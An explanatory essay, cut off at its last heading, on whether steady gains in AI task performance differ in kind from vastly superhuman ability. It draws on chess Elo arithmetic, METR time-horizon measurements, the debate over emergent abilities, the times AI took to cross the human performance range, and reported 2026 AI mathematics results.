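# Whether gradual gains in AI task performance differ in kind from vastly superhuman performance

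## What is being compared: gains relative to people, and ability far beyond them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at many tasks in small steps, which people usually describe by comparison with human performance. Chess has one of the longest records. In 1967 Mac Hack VI, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in four human tournaments, winning three games, drawing three and losing twelve. One win was against a player rated 1510, close to the average for American tournament players at the time. In 2026 Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary computer, has an estimated rating of about 3650, while the best humans are rated a little above 2800. These ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected score against each other. The gap of 800 points between Stockfish and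 the best humans is only approximate, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. Still, no human has a realistic chance of beating Stockfish from the normal starting position. The last major match between a program and a world champion was in 2006, and the program won.

A long run of small improvements connects the two programs. The question is whether the result of such a run is more of the same or something different in kind. On one view, competition stays ordinary however good the systems get. AI wins some tasks or customers and loses others, and people respond in the usual ways, such as through price, specialisation, retraining and regulation. On another view, ability far beyond any human or human organisation is a different regime, with its own economics, strategy and safety problems. Chess cannot settle the question, because so little depends on who wins at chess,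 but it provides terms for discussing it.

### A ladder of relative ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, set out a series of levels in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Each level describes a machine's ability in one domain relative to that of the people it works for or competes with.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
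|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, but capable of a surprising move | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some; better at some parts, worse at others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptional humans | Chess just before 1996 |
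| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the result | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above the human range, or winning in ways that humans do not understand | Arithmetic, by speed; first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect; no better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 |

The date for "efficient" is the weakest entry. Yudkowsky attached a request for a citation to it.

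Because the levels are relative to people, one machine can be at two levels at once. Deep Thought, a chess computer of the late 1980s, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and lost both its games to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a year later. The order of the levels also isn't fixed. Humans can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe in an afternoon, so optimal play there is not superhuman. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if the strength of its play shocks masters but it has odd weak spots that a master can see.

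Yudkowsky drew up the ladder to mark what people can safely assume about a system at each level. An infrahuman system might surprise its operators with a tactic, but not with the overall result. People can't count on winning a contest against a par-human system. An efficient system will see any opportunity a human would see, and a strongly superhuman system may win even from a much worse starting position.

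### AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends the comparison from single games to nearly everything people do with their minds. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It must do this on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Taking 20,000 experts as the low end, that is 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about one year.

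The definition allows the experts only the technology of 2010 because people with better tools perform better, and in the extreme case they could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered another definition, under which a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. This applies Yudkowsky's term "efficient" to all tasks. They set it aside, partly because the bar could be far higher if people can use AI to amplify their abilities, and partly because it suggests that humans would be obsolete, even though it would still take humans to use the system for anything they find worthwhile.

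Other writers define the same labels differently. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reserve ASI for a general system that outperforms every individual human. A system slightly better than the best person at each task would meet that definition but fall well short of the one used by Genewein and colleagues. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full AGI" for a system that can do roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree about whether it is AGI. The term "vastly superhuman" is less ambiguous if it is used only for systems that meet the DeepMind bar of outperforming large, well-organised groups of human experts at nearly all tasks.

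Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on one continuum. They ground this in the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ runs over all computable environments, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so that simpler environments weigh more. Nobody can compute the score, and the DeepMind team use it as a guide to thinking, not as a test. With ideal algorithms it rises smoothly as computing power grows. Yet the same team describe ASI as a "clear step change" above AGI. There is no contradiction. Two points on a smooth scale can lie very far apart, and a smooth scale of ability leaves open what happens in the world as a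 system moves along it. (ASI in this sense would still have limits, physical and logical ones among them.)

The definition is hard to test in practice, as its authors admit. A direct test would need thousands of experts and ten years, and someone who gave an ASI only everyday errands would not recognise it as one.

### What "different in kind" can mean

People who say that vastly superhuman AI would differ in kind may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

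People who say the two differ in kind may mean that a smooth change in ability can produce a sharp change in outcome. Suppose a safeguard stops every attacker up to the level of a good human professional. A small gain in skill that takes an attacker past that level would then change the outcome from complete failure to complete success.

They may mean a reversal, where an effect changes sign. For example, a strong player's advice improves a weak chess program's moves. As the program gets better, the advice helps less, and past some point a player who overrules the program mostly makes its moves worse, even though the player's advice is as good as before.

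Or they may mean that people lose the ability to correct the system's errors. As long as someone can notice an error, stop the system and repair the damage, the harm is limited. If the system is too capable for its supervisors to judge, or controls too much for them to stop it, the error goes uncorrected. Stockfish plays chess far better than its users, but they haven't lost this ability, because any of them can close the program.

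All three involve a threshold, meaning a point at which a small further gain sharply changes an outcome, reverses its direction or makes it irreversible. Such a point could exist for wages, say, without existing for warfare or supervision.

### Level, speed and breadth

How far a system is above people is also a separate matter from how fast it got there, though people often conflate them when arguing about AI. Chess programs took about forty years to get from Mac Hack's twelve losses to the last championship match, but that slow progress did not help the human players at the end. Progress could also be very rapid and then stop around the level of a good professional. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). They do not claim to know whether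 this produces linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. The pace of progress matters mostly for how long people have to adapt. The speed at which a finished system works, however, is part of its level of ability, since a system that does ten years of research in one year is more capable than a system that needs all ten.

Breadth matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues grade systems separately on performance and generality. Stockfish and AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, get the highest grade for performance and the lowest for generality. Nearly all the people who lose to Stockfish already earn their living at something else, and the rest could. If a system were superhuman at almost everything, the only alternative left would be work that specifically requires a human being. Long experience with machines that are superhuman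 at single tasks is therefore weaker evidence about ASI than it might seem.

Real systems fall between these cases. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose recording what percentage of a human sample a system outperforms on each. They expect systems to perform unevenly across the faculties. A system that is far ahead in nine faculties and below the median in one is likely to struggle with some ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues point out that by the time a system reaches the median on most tasks and counts as AGI, it will already be superhuman at many.

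### The trouble with "human level"

"Human level" covers a wide range of performance, and where a system falls relative to it depends on which humans it is compared with, at what cost, with what tools and in how much time.

Researchers compare AI systems with very different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR used professionals in software, machine learning and security with about five years' experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, sets a still higher standard. At least two specialists attempt each task after 4 to 16 hours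 of paid reading, and only the best attempt counts. A system could easily outperform the median adult yet do much worse than the best specialist. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Since few people are radiologists, it was better at the task than nearly everyone alive, but it was still par-human by the standard of the profession.

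Cost can also change how an AI system compares with people. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, by trying each puzzle 1,024 times at about $3,000 a puzzle. A person can solve one for about $5. Such figures date quickly, because Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023.

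Tools are harder to account for, because the people in these comparisons now often use AI themselves. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) and *TasteVal* both handle this reasonably, but they measure different things. *AppSci-Bench* tests whether language models can build working AI agents. Two people attempted each task and could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the machine's entries. The machine did worse than the better of the two human attempts on most tasks. This is weak evidence because there were only two people per task, and it measures how much a person adds to the model. The *TasteVal* experts also had Opus 4.8 to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so *TasteVal* compares human judgement with machine judgement.

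The comparison also depends on how much time people get. The *AppSci-Bench* participants had a soft limit of four hours, and someone who does worse than a model in that time might do better than it if given forty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state how long the human participants had and what resources they could use, because people, like models, can score below their real ability when the conditions are poor.

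The choice of human baseline matters most when machines and people perform at similar levels. Stockfish would beat the average club player, the world champion or a committee of grandmasters at any sensible time limit, so it makes little difference which of them serves as the baseline. The same would hold for ASI, unless the humans had comparable AI helping them.

### Who holds what

The main proponents of the continuity view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" with large effects that societies can absorb as they absorbed earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues for a difference in kind in *The Three AI Pills* (2026). He treats belief in AGI and belief in ASI as separate commitments and thinks only the second justifies safety measures that require serious sacrifices. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book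 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jan Kulveit and colleagues hold that gradual progress may still be dangerous, because people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states a little at a time, without the loss becoming obvious at any one step.

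## How small gains in skill turn into near-certain success

The arithmetic that links skill to results is the same for people and machines, so both sides of this dispute can accept it. A steady rise in skill can make results very one-sided, and how soon depends on whether the work is a contest, how many steps it has and how people score it.

### Contests

On the Elo scale, a player's expected score per game is

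$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players each expect 50%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%.

A player's expected score rises smoothly as their rating improves relative to their opponent's. It goes from 9% at 400 points behind to 91% at 400 points ahead, and changes fastest when the two are level. The first 100 points of lead add 14 percentage points, while going from 700 to 800 adds less than one. A program that is already far ahead therefore scores only slightly better if it improves further.

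Each 100 points added to the rating gap divides the weaker side's odds by about 1.8, however far behind it already is. In a single game, it hardly matters whether the underdog's expected score is 1.7% or 1%. A drop of that size matters much more to a burglar who can try a thousand doors and needs only one to open.

Repetition can turn a modest advantage into near-certain success without any gain in skill. Ignoring draws, a player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating wins 64% of single games, over 90% of 25-game matches and more than 99% of 101-game matches. But if each game carried its own prize, the same player would win only about 64% of the prizes.

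This assumes that a single rating can describe a player's skill. A system with a weak spot that opponents can find will lose more often than its rating implies.

### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks can have one-sided results even without an opponent. Suppose a task has n steps, the worker gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the task fail. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ.

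| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes mistakes ten times rarer. A worker who failed most 100-step tasks would now complete about nine in ten, and could handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate as before.

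Catching mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. A worker who is 99% reliable at each step but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten does as well as one who is 99.9% reliable.

A better worker may also need fewer steps. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a weak programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and spends twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Halving both the number of steps and the error rate, from 100 steps at 99% reliability each to 50 steps at 99.5%, raises the chance of success from 37% to 78%. The essay argues that a modest increase in ability can therefore move a task from "unachievable" to "straightforward". It also predicts that AI will master tasks one after another, as it becomes capable enough for each. In that case, success at any one task could rise steeply while the range of tasks AI can do grows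 gradually.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon applies a similar idea to real AI systems. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then has an AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, attempt each task several times, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. In a research note of March 2026, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

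$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent. If β is 1, each doubling of the horizon improves a model's odds on a given task by as much as 120 Elo points would, and four doublings take its success rate from 20% to 80%.

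In January METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Four doublings take a little over two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate, which is quick but still gradual.

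In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

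Time horizon estimates well below 16 hours are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time is therefore more robust, though the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

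It is also unclear how far the trend holds outside tasks that a computer can score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

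Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, citing data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real work is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark, but a few months at one company is a short record for inferring a trend.

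### From sometimes to reliably

A 50% success rate is too low for much useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, although the two doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains the gap with a version of pⁿ. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

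On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon is about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and for every model the estimated failure rate fell as the task went on. A falling failure rate would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model implies, but less reliable at short ones. Ord also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with near-certainty. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more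 very short tasks to measure one.

Ord may have given up the half-life too readily. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone can't show that the failure rate falls within tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. It will complete 60% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 60% success at one hour would imply only 13% at four hours. The failure rate seems to fall over time even though it is constant within each task.

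Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. Using METR's data on such attempts, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data sets, the rates appear to rise, as they would if early errors caused later ones. They could also appear to rise because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI. The apparent rise depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data set it disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed on people.

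The repeated attempts also show that a 50% success rate is largely a mixture of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, across all the models in METR's newer data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A model may therefore go from failure to success on a particular task more abruptly than the average curve suggests.

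### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Researchers had already argued over whether such jumps were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected many examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

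Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If per-digit accuracy p rises smoothly, the score on an n-digit answer is roughly pⁿ, which stays near zero and then climbs. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they counted in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

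Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text and found that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that several supposedly unpredictable jumps followed smooth S-shaped curves that they could forecast from weaker models.

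Partial credit is useful for forecasting because it can show progress before any answer is fully correct. The jump in fully correct answers is still real for users, because a sum with one wrong digit is a wrong answer to them.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

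### Rank and absolute quality

The value of a small gain in skill depends on whether people are rewarded for their rank or for the absolute quality of their work. When firms bid for a contract, the lowest acceptable bid wins, whether it is lower by 1% or by half, and the other bidders get nothing. Games and wars work in much the same way. In other activities, the reward depends on absolute quality. If one doctor diagnoses 91 patients in 100 correctly and another 90, seeing the better doctor brings a small benefit. A bridge that carries its load is no less useful because a rival engineer could have designed a stronger one.

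Even where only rank counts, a slightly better player isn't guaranteed to win, since someone with a 100-point Elo lead still loses many games. A small lead makes victory nearly certain when chance plays little part, or when many encounters are combined into one result, as in the 101-game match.

Tasks judged on absolute quality can also have sharp thresholds. A bridge either holds its load or collapses, and software with one serious fault may be useless. But the task fixes these thresholds, and skill far beyond them adds little. In a contest, the threshold is the best rival's skill, which rises as the rival improves. If every chess player gained 200 Elo points, nobody's expected score would change, whereas patients would benefit if every doctor got better at diagnosis.

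The same skill can matter both in absolute terms and relative to competitors. Patients benefit from more accurate diagnoses, while companies that sell diagnostic programs compete on rank. If two programs were available to every hospital at the same price, the one that was right 91% of the time could take the whole market from the one that was right 90% of the time, while patients would get one more correct diagnosis in every hundred.

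## How quickly machines have passed through the human range

People can compete with a machine only while the two are fairly close in skill. How long that lasts depends on the gap between the weakest and strongest people, and on how fast the machine improves. If the gap is small, a machine could go from worse than the weakest person to better than the strongest before workers have time to retrain or governments to pass laws.

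### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Scott Alexander sets out the argument in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. The average person and Albert Einstein have almost the same brain, while a mouse's brain differs enormously from a chimpanzee's. If a scale of intelligence measures neurons or the amount of evolution needed to produce the difference, the step from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny. People tend to picture a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein at roughly equal intervals instead. Someone with that picture who sees AI reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might expect it to reach an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. In Alexander's illustration, AI could reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

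The argument assumes that improving a machine takes effort in proportion to the distance covered on this biological scale. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts this in a passage that Alexander quotes, pointing out that people differ in ability partly because of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. A small biological difference between two people is therefore weak evidence of how much engineering it would take to get a machine from one person's ability to the other's.

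Grace (2015) found in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to Garry Kasparov's level, and that backgammon programs took about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest cases of machines passing quickly through the human range were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

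Grace saw reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas brains may gain more from size. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates at roughly one third with intelligence, so a doubling would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which Grace puts at around 300 Elo points. An AI that scaled like this would cross the human range five to ten times as fast for the same growth in hardware. The estimate is very rough, because it extends a weak correlation among people with similar brains to a brain twice the size.

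Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried several ways to reconcile them. One possibility he considered was that people play chess with brains that evolved for other things, so a beginner uses hardly any of the brain's power and a master uses much more. The human range could then be wide in chess and narrow elsewhere. But driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains did evolve to do, and self-driving cars also seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

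Alexander also considered that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Par-human performance is usually a mix like this, but Alexander still found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often.

In his last suggestion, he drops the idea that the human range is narrow. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that took five years to reach 20 would need another 45 to reach 200 at the same pace. But on this scale, evolution would have produced a huge increase in intelligence in a short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists, so the machine's pace might not stay the same.

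### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts later dated the crossing more carefully for several tasks. For each task, its researchers chose a lower and an upper mark of human performance and looked for the year a machine first passed each mark.

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of about 800 | Higher rating than any human's | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
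| Go | Better than a human beginner | Level with the world's best player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beats someone who has just learned the game | Beats a strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 81% of images right | 94.9% of images right | 2012–2015 | 3 |

In chess, the date when machines passed the best humans is firmer than the date when they entered the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 in 2006, higher than any human rating before or since. The start date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a 1957 program rated at about 800 but names no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end date would shorten the crossing from 49 years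 to 40, but winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

Based on AI Impacts' dates, chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year. At that pace, the best program took about 19 years to go from an expected score of 9% against a given player to 91%, so each player had a long period of real competition.

Go programs competed with amateurs for decades but overtook the best professionals in less than two years. Alexander noted that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten any professional in a fair game. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) chose 2017 as the end date for the crossing because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and a newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. She relied on informed guesses about the early programs because they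 rarely played people in tournaments.

The StarCraft figure stops short of superhuman play. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts from the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs had told him that a program could beat a new player from the beginning without seeing hidden information. He counts to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. With a stricter limit on its speed, AlphaStar would have compared less well with professionals.

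ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a player gets five guesses at what each one shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five AI Impacts staff and friends as its "beginners", who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The upper mark was the better score of two people who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody trains for years to classify photographs, so a talented specialist might do much better. AI crossed the range quickly partly because the beginner and upper marks were close together.

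The measured length of the crossing depends on the thresholds chosen. A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, treats the same annotator's error rate of 5.1% as average human performance and counts a system as superhuman only when it makes half as many errors. With these thresholds, the crossing took four years instead of three, from 2013 to 2017. For limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, the project found 18 years between a program that was better than average and one that nobody could beat.

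These uncertainties could move a date by several years, or by a decade for the oldest programs, but the board game crossings would still not be fast. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people compare themselves with computers only in fields where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, for example. Tasks that machines mastered almost at once rarely appear in such a list, so the list probably makes crossings look slower than they usually are.

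### Mathematics since 2025

In mathematics, AI has moved through the top of the human range very quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

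The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced it with a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The change was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain some of the rise, but they can't explain most of it.

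Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers yet. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Larger claims followed in September, October and November.

On 8 September, OpenAI presented a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming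 language that lets software check every logical step. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct and said people had already been closing in on a solution.

The Clay Institute has not accepted the proof, and could not have done so yet. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must first appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and two years must pass. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had also used AI, claimed a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had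 not released by 25 November.

OpenAI's October release is much harder to judge. It contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two relied on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI revised another 14. Many manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

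Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it reflects only the errors found so far. The model's success rate is also unclear, because OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

The most famous of these results is also the best verified. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a widely used library of Lean mathematics, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted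 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in early December the Clay Institute still hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay problems would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

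This doesn't show that AI has surpassed human mathematicians. Alpöge chose the approach, although he says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Mathematicians are also still reading a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, he solved the problem alone at about the same time.

A mathematician quoted by Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, compared the Navier–Stokes proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. No program's rating passed the best human's until nine years after that match. If the comparison holds, AI is near the top of the human range in mathematics but has not clearly left it. It can already produce far more mathematics than any person, even if many of the 722 manuscripts turn out to be wrong.

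### Faster crossings or different tests

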